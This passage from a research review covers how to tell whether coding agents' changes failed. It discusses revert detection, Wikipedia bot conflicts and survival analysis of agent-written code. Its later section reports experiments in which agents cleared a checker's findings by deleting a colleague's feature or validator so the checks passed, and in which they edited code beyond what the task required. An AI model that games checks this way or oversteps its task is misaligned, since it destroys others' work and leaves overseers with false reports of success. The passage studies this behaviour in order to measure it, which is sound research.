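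The method also raises false alarms. In *Revisiting reverts*, Flöck and colleagues criticised it for misclassifying too many edits as reverts and for missing real ones. Analysts must also decide which edits count as reversed when several lie between the two matching versions. *Dynamics of Disagreement*, a study of conflicts between Wikipedia editors, considered counting them all but counted only the first. Suppose a colleague breaks a file, an agent then makes a sound change to it, and a third person restores the version from before both edits. Counting every edit marks the agent's sound change as reversed. Counting only the first avoids that error, but it would miss a faulty edit by the agent if that edit came second.

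### Inverse-patch overlap

The third detector allows for reversals that are incomplete or mixed with other work. It measures how much of the agent's change a later commit has undone:

1. List the lines that the agent's change added and the lines that it deleted.
2. In a later commit to the same file, count how many of the added lines it removes and how many of the deleted lines it restores.
3. Divide the sum of these two counts by the total number of lines that the agent added or deleted.
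4. If the result reaches a chosen threshold, mark the change as reversed.

For example, an agent adds 40 lines to a configuration file and deletes 10. A developer later makes a commit titled "clean up config" that removes 36 of the added lines and restores 9 of the deleted ones. The overlap is (36 + 9) / (40 + 10) = 45/50 = 0.9, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 finds the reversal. The first detector misses it because the title contains neither "revert" nor an identifier. Identity matching misses it because four of the agent's lines are still in the file and one of the original lines is still missing. The later-fix rule and SZZ also miss it, because both start from bug fixes and this commit's title doesn't identify it as one.

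The overlap would stay the same if the clean-up commit also contained 500 unrelated edits, because the calculation divides by the size of the agent's change. The method is therefore well suited to finding reversals inside large commits.

However, a high overlap does not always mean somebody restored the earlier state. Suppose the developer had deleted all 40 of the agent's lines, written 30 new ones and restored none of the original 10. The overlap would be 40/50 = 0.8, which reaches the threshold even though this is a rewrite. Moving the agent's 40 lines to another file would give the same figure, though the agent's code would still be in use. Reporting the removed and restored shares separately helps. In the clean-up, the developer removed 90% of the added lines and restored 90% of the deleted ones, while in the rewrite the shares are 100% and 0%. If the agent only added lines, there is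 nothing to restore, and the overlap alone cannot distinguish a reversal from a rewrite.

Some reversals fall below the threshold because they happen in stages. If three commits each remove 12 of the added lines and restore 3 of the deleted ones, each has an overlap of only 0.3. Comparing the agent's change with the file at the end of the observation window gives an overlap of 0.9 again, but several people may have contributed to that reversal for different reasons.

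Small changes cause the opposite problem. An agent that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60 deletes one line and adds one. If someone later sets the limit back to 30, for whatever reason, the overlap is 1. Blank lines and closing brackets can also match by accident, so it makes sense to exclude them from the count.

Comparing lines exactly also fails if somebody renames a variable before the reversal. One remedy is to accept nearly identical lines. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa et al., 2026) presents a tool that links agent-written code to the prompts behind it and has to recognise that code after small edits. The tool compares the old and new versions of an edited block using BLEU, a score of textual similarity, and still attributes the block to the agent if the score is above 0.75. In a survey, more than 83% of the 24 participants agreed with the tool's attributions in four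 of five scenarios. This is limited support for the threshold, because participants judged screenshots and did not use the tool.

Tracybot also attaches a new note to a commit after an amendment or rebase, so the code stays linked to its prompts. Developers can export the reasoning behind a change as a decision record, which the tool marks as "superseded" once none of the change's lines remain. It would not mark the record for the 40-line change as superseded, because four of those lines remain.

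The table shows how the three detectors do on each way of undoing a change.

| How somebody undid the change | Messages and branch names | Identity matching | Inverse-patch overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted it by hand in an unrelated commit | Misses it | Finds it if the file returns exactly to its earlier version | Finds it if enough lines match |
| Reverted it, then squashed the commits | Finds it only if the revert message survives | Finds it if the file returns exactly to its earlier version | Finds it if enough lines match |
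| Dropped it from the history | Misses it | Needs a copy of the old history | Needs a copy of the old history |
| Switched the feature off | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rolled back the deployment | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Detecting the reversals in the last two rows requires other records, such as a log of who changed which setting or which version was in service each day. If the setting is stored in the repository, the history will contain a commit that changes it, but that commit has an overlap of zero because it touches none of the agent's lines.

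### How often this happens to agents' changes

No published study appears to have measured the share of agents' changes that people or other agents undo without documenting the reversal. The rate of documented reverts isn't enough to estimate that share, because nobody knows the ratio of undocumented to documented reversals.

Several studies come close to measuring undocumented reversals. Gupta calls the share of an agent's merged lines that are still in the file three months later "the gold-standard quality signal", but his company does not store the differences between file versions, so he cannot calculate it. Nor can he calculate inverse-patch overlap, which is how closely a later change matches the reverse of an earlier one. According to a summary by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Rahman and Shihab found that people modified agents' code less often than human code, but that the modifications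 were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. Some of those corrections may have been undocumented reversals, but the summary does not separate them from other fixes. Khemissi and colleagues looked at later pull requests that explicitly mention an agent's earlier one, which excludes undocumented reversals.

### What Wikipedia's bots show

Wikipedia has much fuller records. Its software stores the successive versions of every article, and the bots that edit it, mostly simple programs with fixed tasks, normally use their own accounts. Researchers can therefore find every exact reversal of one bot's edit by another, whether or not anyone announced it.

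In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) used identity matching to find reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. They identified 1,549 bots. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human reverted other humans 3 times on average. They described the bots' reverts as sterile "fights" that sometimes lasted years, and took them as evidence that even simple, well-meaning bots can end up in continuous disagreement.

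Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that the higher count for bots, 105, did not mean that bots fought more than humans. Bots make far more edits than people, and their edits are less likely to be reverts and less likely to be reverted by others. The researchers also found that most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, argued that most of these reverts were not disagreements. They also used identity matching, and collected 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in the articles of seven language editions up to 2016. They then read individual cases, worked out what each bot was doing, and used more than 60 patterns in the bots' edit summaries to sort the rest. Two kinds of routine link maintenance made up 95.8% of the reverts.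 Their most cautious estimate was that no more than 4% were conflicts over an article's content, and they thought the likely figure was about 0.5%.

Maintenance can look like a fight, as it did with two Wikipedia bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot. Wikipedia has pages that forward readers from an alternative title to the main article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a forwarding page to match. Seven months later another editor restored the old title, and DarknessBot updated the forwarding page again. That edit restored the exact version from before Xqbot's change, so identity matching counts it as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. Both bots ran the same code, and both edits were correct at the time.

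The largest case came after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Those bots had spent years adding links to other language editions in the text of articles. Wikipedia had since moved the links to a central database, and its editors had approved Addbot to remove the old copies. A scoring rule that counts every reversal as a failure would have given the older bots more than 100,000 failures for work that was useful until the database replaced it.

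The two papers also seem to disagree about whether bots retaliate. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots returned each other's reverts more than humans did, while Geiger and Halfaker found that 93.9% of the reverts drew no revert in return. Much of the difference probably arises because Geiger and Halfaker counted pairs of bots on a single article, whereas Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair over time. Two maintenance bots that each follow human renamings will sometimes undo each other's edits on different articles, and over the years this can look like retaliation.

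Geiger and Halfaker make the stronger case, because they checked what the edits were for. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they had a stake in the question, but they published their data and code so that others could check the classification. Their estimate covers only exact restorations, and they acknowledge that the share of conflicts might be different among partial reverts.

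In one of the real fights, the reverts were poor evidence of which bot was at fault. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, CyberBot II deleted them again, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. A rule that labels every reverted edit a failure would have included AnomieBOT's sound repairs as well as CyberBot II's damage. Searching the edit summaries would not have identified the faulty bot either, because the summaries for CyberBot II's deletions still read "Rescuing 1 sources".

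The timing of a reversal gives some indication of its cause. Among Geiger and Halfaker's cases, reversals in known fights and edits described as reverts mostly came within minutes to a day of the original edit, while bots usually did link maintenance months or years later. But quick reversals can also be routine. When an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. These removals cluster at 7 and 30 days, the most common lengths of a lock. A code repository would show a similar pattern if an agent added a temporary workaround for a weekend sale and a developer removed it on Monday.

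A reversal therefore does not show that the original change was a failure, and labelling every reversed change as a failure can make the labels worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the rule caught 40 of the 100 failures and wrongly labelled 9 of the 900 sound changes. Suppose inverse-patch overlap finds 30 more reversed changes, of which 10 were failures and 20 were sound work that the company no longer needed. If the company labels all 30 as failures, sensitivity rises from 40% to 50%, but the false-alarm rate also rises, from 1% to 3.2%.

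To separate the 10 from the 20, the company needs to know why somebody undid each change. Geiger and Halfaker could sort hundreds of thousands of reverts because English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative edit summaries. An undocumented reversal in code has no such explanation. The developer who wrote "clean up config" may have removed the agent's lines because they charged customers twice, or because the company had changed its payment provider. The overlap is 0.9 in both cases, so someone has to ask the developer or look for an incident report from the same week.

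## When is a rewrite evidence of failure?

A reversal at least shows that somebody preferred the earlier code. A rewrite replaces the agent's work with new code, which may repair the old code, extend it or adapt it to a change elsewhere. Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates discounts, and a developer replaces it two months later. She may have found that it gave some customers the discount twice, she may have needed it to handle a second currency, or the company may have moved to a new pricing service. The agent's change failed only in the first case, but the version history shows old lines removed and different lines added in all three.

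Some rewrites hardly alter what the code does. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* describes a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" in the open-source project lingo.dev. The commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, changing only names, values or formatting in 111 of them and the structure of the code in the other 17. Because the title contains the word "fix", a keyword search would misclassify this style change as the repair of a defect.

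A single rewrite is ambiguous, so researchers have mostly compared large numbers of them. If agents write worse code than people do, developers should replace the agents' code sooner on average.

### Measuring how long code lasts

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's death after treatment. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applies these methods to lines of code. A line is "born" when a maintainer merges the pull request that adds it, and "modified" when a later commit changes or deletes it. A line that nobody has touched by the end of the study is "censored", which means that it lasted at least that long, but how much longer it will last is unknown.

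Censored lines are easy to mishandle. Imagine ten lines from an agent. Developers modify two of them on day 20. Four others come from a later merge, so the study ends when they are only 60 days old and still untouched. Of the remaining four, developers modify one on day 100 and leave three alone. Treating every untouched line as a permanent survivor gives a survival rate of 70%. Dropping the four late lines gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both mistakes by using each line only for as long as the study observed it:

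S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), multiplied over every modification time tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of lines modified at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unmodified and under observation just before tᵢ. In the example, S(100) = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so an estimated 60% of lines remain unmodified beyond day 100.

Researchers compare agent code with human code using Cox regression, which estimates a single hazard ratio for all ages of code. The hazard is the rate at which developers modify the lines that have lasted until a given age, and the hazard ratio is the hazard for agent lines divided by the hazard for human lines. If developers modify 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on a certain day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they modify 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining agent lines. A ratio below 1 therefore means that developers modify agent code later than human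 code, and a ratio above 1 means sooner. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

Projects differ greatly in how often they change their code, so the better studies give each project its own baseline hazard, h₀(t). The model then compares lines written by an agent only with lines written by humans in the same project.

### Agent code and human code in the same projects

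Rahman and colleagues tested what they call the "disposable code" hypothesis, the worry that projects merge agents' code quickly and replace it soon afterwards. They took 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 repositories in the AIDev dataset, 1,470 by agents and 1,332 by humans. They followed the 854,139 lines these added until 31 December 2025, which gave every line at least five months.

They grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as assistants whose work a developer starts and reviews, and classed Devin separately as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks. The grouping follows how the companies present their products and does not show how closely anyone supervised a particular pull request.

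A few enormous pull requests contribute many of the lines, so the researchers had to decide how much each should count. In their example, a repository has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. Developers modified 91% of the code if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. The main analysis weighted pull requests equally and excluded third-party code and automatically generated files.

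On this measure, developers modified agents' lines later than human lines in the same repository, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). The ratio was 0.76 for the supervised agents and 0.95 for Devin, whose code did not differ detectably from human code. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, none of the differences was statistically significant. The ratio for all agents fell from 1.01 in the first 14 days after the merge to 0.65 after day 90.

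These results count against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but they are weaker evidence that it is good. A line may last because it works, because nobody has found the defect in it, or because nobody has a reason to open the file. Adjusting for the history of each file moved the ratio from 0.83 to 0.88, so the choice of files explains about a quarter of the difference. The merge date matters too. Among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025 onwards, developers also modified Devin's code later than they modified human code, with a ratio of 0.61.

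### Nine measurement choices

The same three researchers then asked how far their result depended on how they had measured it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* examines nine choices that researchers have to make in any such study. Five determine what they observe: how to follow a line through later commits, which files to keep, whether to count lines or larger units, which edits count as modifications, and how long to watch. Two are statistical choices about whether to compare code across repositories or only within them, and how to calculate the uncertainty. The last two are how to infer the reason for an edit and how to identify who made it.

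A line's number changes whenever somebody inserts text above it, so a tracker that looks for the line at its old number finds different text and records a modification. Identity tracking follows the line itself, even when it moves or its file is renamed. On the same sample of code, tracking by line number counted 64.5% of human-written lines as modified, while identity tracking counted 29.0%. One of the researchers then checked 299 lines by hand. An estimated 98.7% of the modifications that identity tracking reported were real, compared with 35.9% for tracking by line number.

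The other choices moved the estimate for Devin from far below 1 to well above it. All figures in this table use identity tracking and compare Devin's code with human code across all repositories.

| What the analysis counts | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line equally, with third-party and generated files left in | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Every line equally, without those files | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
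| Every pull request equally | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of consecutive added lines equally | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Every line equally, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

The first figure is so low because rewrites of third-party and generated files made human code look short-lived. Human pull requests had added 96% of the lines in those files, most of them in one bundled file, and projects rewrite such files wholesale whenever they rebuild their software.

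Much of the rest is explained by a single pull request, in which Devin added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines make up 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and later commits modified only 4.8% of them, so Devin's code looks durable when every line counts equally. The pull request loses most of its influence when pull requests count equally, and it was merged too late to be included when the analysis requires eight months of follow-up. The longer follow-up itself made no difference, since the ratio was 1.72 when the researchers kept only the older pull requests but tracked them for just five months.

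All of these ways of counting are valid. Counting lines helps estimate how much of Devin's code a project will have to replace, while counting pull requests shows how a typical contribution fares.

The researchers built a specification curve by running the same comparison under every workable combination of choices and setting the results side by side. They ran 88 combinations, or specifications, with 22 for each group of agents across repositories and 22 for each group within repositories. They calculated the uncertainty in more than one way. Each cell below gives the number of specifications in which developers modified agent code later than human code, showed no detectable difference, or modified it sooner.

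| Agents | Comparison | Lines treated as independent | Errors clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Across repositories | 21 later, 0 no difference, 1 sooner | 13 later, 9 no difference, 0 sooner |
| Supervised | Within repositories | 21 later, 0 no difference, 1 sooner | 11 later, 10 no difference, 1 sooner |
| Devin | Across repositories | 5 later, 2 no difference, 15 sooner | 1 later, 18 no difference, 3 sooner |
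| Devin | Within repositories | 11 later, 4 no difference, 7 sooner | 0 later, 22 no difference, 0 sooner |

The direction holds for the supervised agents, with 42 of their 44 estimates below 1. The two exceptions both use the unreliable tracking by line number. The researchers also shuffled the "agent" and "human" labels among the pull requests 500 times and reran the analyses. The shuffled data rarely produced as many "later" results as the real data (p = 0.008). However, this is mainly a finding about Copilot, the only one of the four whose own interval excluded 1, with a ratio of 0.65 within repositories.

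### Why clustering changes the verdict on Devin

Of the 22 comparisons across repositories, 15 show developers modifying Devin's code sooner than human code when lines are treated as independent, but only 3 do when standard errors are clustered by repository. Clustering changes the confidence intervals but not the hazard ratios.

Lines of code in the same project are not independent observations, because they tend to change together. Suppose a team adopts a new formatting tool, and one commit alters 5,000 of an agent's lines. A model that treats lines as independent counts that one decision as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence that the agent's code doesn't last, which makes the interval too narrow. Clustering by repository accounts for this. The width of the interval then depends mostly on how many projects the data cover, and adding more lines from the same projects narrows it very little.

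With every line counted equally, developers modify Devin's code at an estimated 0.90 times the human rate. With clustering, the interval runs from 0.43 to 1.89, so the true rate may be anywhere from about half to almost twice the human rate. Treating the lines as independent narrows the interval to 0.88 to 0.91, which makes it look nearly certain that Devin's code lasts longer than human code. Clustering also removes most of the results that point the other way. The three "sooner" results that remain are no more than the shuffled labels tend to produce.

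Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the within-repository comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more. If developers replaced Devin's code twice as fast as human code, this study would probably have missed it, so its results don't show that the two last equally long.

### Inferring the reason for a rewrite

Even a reliable hazard ratio does not distinguish repairing a defect from adding a feature, so researchers sort the later commits by intent. The usual categories are corrective (repairing a defect), adaptive (fitting the code to new circumstances), perfective (improving it) and preventive (avoiding future trouble, for example by adding tests). The boundaries vary between studies. *Will It Survive?* classes a new feature as perfective, while the re-examination classes it as adaptive.

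The traditional method searches commit messages for keywords, which can misclassify many commits. *Will It Survive?* used the keyword "auth" to find security work, which it counts as preventive. But coding agents often add a line starting with "Co-authored-by" to their commit messages, and that contains "auth". When the rules matched parts of words, they classified 29.7% of commits that modified agent code as preventive, and 18.8% of those that modified human code. Matching only whole words reduced the shares to 3.9% and 3.5%. If the researchers had missed the problem, they could have reported that agents' code needs far more security work than human code.

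*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested keyword rules and three language models against 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of commits and would have agreed on 40% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.67. The keyword rules scored 0.38, while the language models, alone or combined, scored 0.69 to 0.72. Two people who labelled the same 100 commits had a κ of 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person. Classifying all 5,303 commits with all three models cost about $47.

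The models did just as well when they saw only the commit message and not the code, which suggests that they rely mostly on the developer's own description. They would probably do much worse on vague messages such as "tidy up", where an organisation most needs help. When all three models gave the same label, it matched the human one 86% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority label matched only 54% of the time. A person should therefore read the commits on which the models split, about one in six.

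Keyword rules suggest that people modify Devin's code for different reasons than they modify human code, but no language model's labels confirm this. The rules overcount repairs. They labelled 584 commits as repairs that the models all classified as something else, and made the opposite mistake only 57 times. After correction for the models' known errors, about 24% of the commits that modified earlier code were repairs, whether the supervised agents, Devin or humans had written that code.

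In the hand-labelled commits, repairs made up 28.1% of the modifications to supervised agents' code and 21.1% of those to human code. But this gap is not statistically significant after correcting for testing two groups of agents, and it did not appear in the thousands of commits labelled only by language models.

### Why the published studies disagree

Other researchers have reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile, both about how long agents' code lasts and about why people change it.

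Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Within repositories, they found no significant overall difference between the rates at which agents' and human lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). For corrective edits alone, the ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The agents' lines tended to be newer, so developers had had less time to change them. A simple count ignores this censoring and seems to favour the agents, with 75.8% of their lines surviving compared with 65.6% of human lines.

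Popescu and colleagues, whose work the re-examination summarises, checked code three days, one week and three weeks after it was written. Human commits kept all their lines slightly more often than those of any agent they studied. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found nearly the opposite. He measured churn, the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, divided by the size of the pull request. Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had less churn than humans, and Codex and Devin had about as much.

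Sawada and colleagues, whose study is also summarised in the re-examination, looked at whole files. They found that people mostly changed files written by agents to extend features and files written by humans to fix bugs. This is hard to reconcile with Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code needs more repairs.

Part of Kraishan's result probably comes from dividing by size. The median pull request had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for humans. If two later commits touch the main file in each case, churn per hundred lines is 0.4 for Claude Code and 3.8 for the human. The medians Kraishan reports, 0.5 and 5.3, differ by a similar factor. Before he divided by size, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible.

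His revert rates need similar care because they could be too high or too low. They are 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, many times higher than the rates in other large datasets. He searched for revert messages among the later commits to the most-changed file, so he may have counted commits that reverted somebody else's change to that file. He also acknowledges that searching messages "misses silent rewrites".

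To find out what else explains the disagreement, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied approximate versions of the published methods to its own data. With Popescu and colleagues' method, developers had left 91.7% of human lines untouched after three weeks, compared with 88.6% for Devin and 81.8% for Claude Code. Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%) did better than humans. Comparing code only within the same repositories removed all of these differences except Copilot's advantage. The choice of three weeks also affects the result, because developers in this data changed agents' lines slightly sooner than human lines at first, but the order reversed after about 45 to 60 days. With Kraishan's method, the differences between agents and humans disappeared within repositories too.

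Xia and Miller's finding about repairs is harder to dismiss. The re-examination got a ratio of 0.68 for corrective edits with labels based mainly on keywords, and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither differs significantly from 1, so these results neither confirm nor refute the finding. Xia and Miller already compared code within repositories and clustered their standard errors. Their classifier, which used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, agreed with hand labels at a kappa of 0.94, though on only 100 commits labelled by one person. They also included code merged as late as May 2026, while the re-examination covered only code merged before August 2025, so both studies could be right about the agents they observed. On balance, there is moderate evidence that agents' code needs more repair than human code. This fits the higher rate of verified follow-up fixes that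 Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, but the lower end of Xia and Miller's interval is close to no difference.

Sawada and colleagues' contrary result rests on weaker measurements. They inferred intent from the prefixes developers put in commit messages, such as "fix:", so they classified the lingo.dev restyling as a repair. They also counted every later commit to a file, including those that changed only lines somebody else had added since.

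The studies also differ on who does the rewriting. Sawada and colleagues attribute about 83% of the maintenance of agents' files to humans, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most follow-up fixes came from the agent that wrote the original code. These findings are compatible because the first covers all later work and the second covers only confirmed fixes. In the re-examination, humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code, and when an agent made one, it was nearly always changing its own code.

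An agent that quickly changes its own code may still be completing the original task. Half of Devin's modifications to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. In a sample of 20 Devin modifications, 14 continued the original work, either on the same feature or fix or on the next item in a series. For Copilot the median was 42 days, and 14 of 20 sampled modifications were later maintenance. A rule that treats every early rewrite as a failure would wrongly count Devin's continued work as failure.

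### What a rewrite shows about a change and about an agent

Suppose a company finds that developers have rewritten 40 of its agent's changes. If the share of repairs is about the same as in the re-examination, roughly 10 of the rewrites repaired something and 30 did not. Labelling all 40 changes as failures would produce about 30 false alarms and catch at most 10 real failures. It might catch fewer, because a commit that repairs one defect often alters harmless lines nearby.

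A rewrite is strong evidence that the original change failed when a bug report or a test links the new code to a defect in the old. A bug report may describe the defect. If nobody wrote one, the company can recover both versions from the history and run the same test on each, as long as the test checks something the original task required. For example, if the agent's discount function applies a discount twice and the replacement does not, the agent's change failed. Being unable to handle a second currency would not count as a failure if nobody had asked for that currency at the time.

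An agent's overall rewrite rate depends a good deal on where the agent works. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict whether later commits would touch a file that an agent had changed. A simple model based only on a file's size and recent activity ranked a touched file above an untouched one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for models that used the words in the code. The project's review habits also matter. Xia and Miller found that the hazard ratio of agents' code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review.

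Rewrite rates can make the same group of agents look much better than humans in one project and much worse in another. In the project weave, later commits modified 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of the human lines. In mini-qr, they modified 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of the human lines, though the agents had only 30 lines there.

A company that wants to use rewrites in a trust score should therefore compare its agent with people who work on similar files in the same project, and count confirmed repairs separately from other rewrites. It should also count decisions to rewrite rather than lines, since one commit that replaces 5,000 lines is still one decision. A comparison within a single repository, however large and careful, gives little basis for trusting the agent more or less in another.

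## What happens when the agent quietly removes or rewrites other people's work?

An agent's change can damage code that people wrote, and the usual outcome measures may still count it as a success. Suppose a colleague adds a spreadsheet export to the billing system, and her new file breaks a project rule about which parts of the code may call each other. The company asks its agent to fix the violation, and the agent deletes her file. The violation is gone, the remaining tests pass, and a maintainer merges the change. Nobody has a reason to revert it until a customer reports that the export is missing.

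### Deleting a feature in place of repairing it

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents quietly remove or rewrite other people's work. The experiment used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Most of the defects broke rules that are not evident from the code, such as a ban on console output in certain files or a requirement that every new command come with a test.

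Three models of different sizes, running in the coding agent Claude Code, worked on each pull request five times. When working alone, the agent had to review the pull request and fix any problems it introduced. In the other workflows, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where each violation is and what the repair should achieve. The checker normally warns the agent if it removes a file that the pull request added, and Wynter ran the experiment with and without this warning.

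A separate program, the scorer, then sorted the runs:

1. If any planted defect was still present, the run counted as "not repaired".
2. If all the defects were gone, the scorer looked for the files that the pull request had added, ignoring test files. If one was missing or contained no code, the run counted as "feature removed". A renamed file did not count as missing.
3. If all the defects were gone and all these files still contained code, the run counted as "repaired".

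| Workflow | Model | Repaired | Feature removed | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Haiku 4.5 (small) | 35 | 13 | 77 |
| Alone | Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 59 | 31 | 35 |
| Alone | Fable 5.1 (large) | 56 | 44 | 25 |
| Findings, no deletion warning | Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 19 | 17 |
| Findings, no deletion warning | Sonnet 5.5 | 92 | 29 | 4 |
| Findings, no deletion warning | Fable 5.1 | 108 | 17 | 0 |
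| Findings and deletion warning | Haiku 4.5 | 107 | 7 | 11 |
| Findings and deletion warning | Sonnet 5.5 | 118 | 2 | 5 |
| Findings and deletion warning | Fable 5.1 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that checks only whether the defect is gone counts every removed feature as a success. It would count 100 successes in Fable's 125 runs working alone, but only 56 of these were repairs. It would label 25 of the 69 failed runs as failures, a sensitivity of 0.36. Sensitivity is 0.53 for Sonnet and 0.86 for Haiku, so the rule overstates the largest model's success the most. It also ranks Fable well ahead of Sonnet, although Sonnet made slightly more repairs.

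Giving the agent the checker's findings made this rule even less sensitive. With findings but no deletion warning, Sonnet failed in 33 runs, and the rule would catch 4 of them. Fable failed in 17 runs, all by removing a feature, and the rule would catch none. An agent that has the findings can nearly always clear them, but it sometimes does so without repairing the code.

Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes the checker, so the high repair rates among agents given its findings need independent confirmation. This is less of a concern for the removals by agents working alone, because those runs didn't use the checker. But her team also built the scorer, and nobody has reviewed the final code without knowing which workflow produced it.

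In a real project, the check that flagged the defect would still pass, and so would the tests, unless one of them covers the deleted feature and the agent leaves that test in place. The version history may not help later either. If the colleague adds her export again in a commit called "add spreadsheet export", the history will not show a revert or a bug fix.

Comparing the list of files before and after the agent's work easily reveals a deleted file, but not a feature that the agent removed from inside a file. Among 851 runs that the scorer had marked as repaired, Wynter found 21 in which the agent had deleted a validator, a piece of code that rejects bad input, but kept the file that contained it. The validator needed an import that broke a project rule, so deleting the validator ended the violation. A company could find such cases by comparing the lists of functions in the two versions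 of the code, or by giving both versions an input that the validator should reject.

### Rewriting more than was asked

An agent can also complete its task but change other things along the way. Counting changed lines is a poor way to detect this, because some tasks need large changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested whether each part of a change was needed. It studied patches (sets of code changes) that agents built on 18 models had written for SWE-bench Verified, and included only those that passed the benchmark's tests. All of them would therefore count as successes under the test rule.

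The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it. In their example, a function that reads dates crashes on empty input, and the agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a new type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when they undo the fix, so the other three blocks are not needed.

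Tests don't cover everything a task requires, so this method alone labels too many blocks as unneeded. For the blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, a language model wrote short scripts, called probes, that run the changed code and print the results. The researchers ran the probes on the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the human developer's solution to the same problem. They counted the block as needed if removing it changed the results and the developer's solution behaved like the agent's full patch.

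The tests alone had marked 3,987 blocks of code as unneeded, and the probes removed 1,263 of them from that count. Across 6,724 of the 6,728 patches, 2,717 of 15,191 blocks (18%) still counted as unneeded after the probes, including about 420 that the researchers could not probe. The average patch had a lower share, about 7.5%, because more than half of the patches had only one block, which counts as needed by definition. Most of the unneeded blocks were in patches with many blocks.

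Most of the code that the tests did not need still affects the program's behaviour. Of the 3,559 such blocks that the researchers probed, 1,586 (45%) changed the behaviour in a way that the developer's solution did not, and 408 (11%) had no effect that the probes could detect. Some blocks make the program raise or suppress an error on inputs close to those in the original problem.

Tests are also poor at finding mistakes in unneeded changes. Goel and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs into the patches, and the benchmark's tests caught 83% of those in needed blocks but only 31% of those in unneeded ones. So if an agent asked to fix a rounding error also rewrites a colleague's retry logic, tests are much more likely to miss a mistake in the retry logic than one in the rounding fix.

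Running the program with and without each block would expose the extra behaviour, but a company usually has neither the benchmark's tests nor a developer's solution to compare with. Goel and colleagues tried two substitutes:

- **Existing tests.** They removed every block that the agent's own tests and the project's older tests did not need. This found 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the problem. The method also worked on only 2,495 of the patches.
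- **Self-audit.** They asked a model, usually the one that wrote the patch, to justify every block and drop the rest. About two-thirds of the blocks it dropped were unneeded, but it found only 36% of them.

Neither is accurate enough to remove code automatically, though either could give a reviewer a list of blocks to question.

### Are unrequested edits harmful?

Many developers would welcome some of these extra edits. Tests made up 61% of what Goel and colleagues counted as extra on SWE-bench Verified, documentation 13%, and code only 21%. The added tests caught 68% of the artificial bugs, including some that the benchmark's own tests missed.

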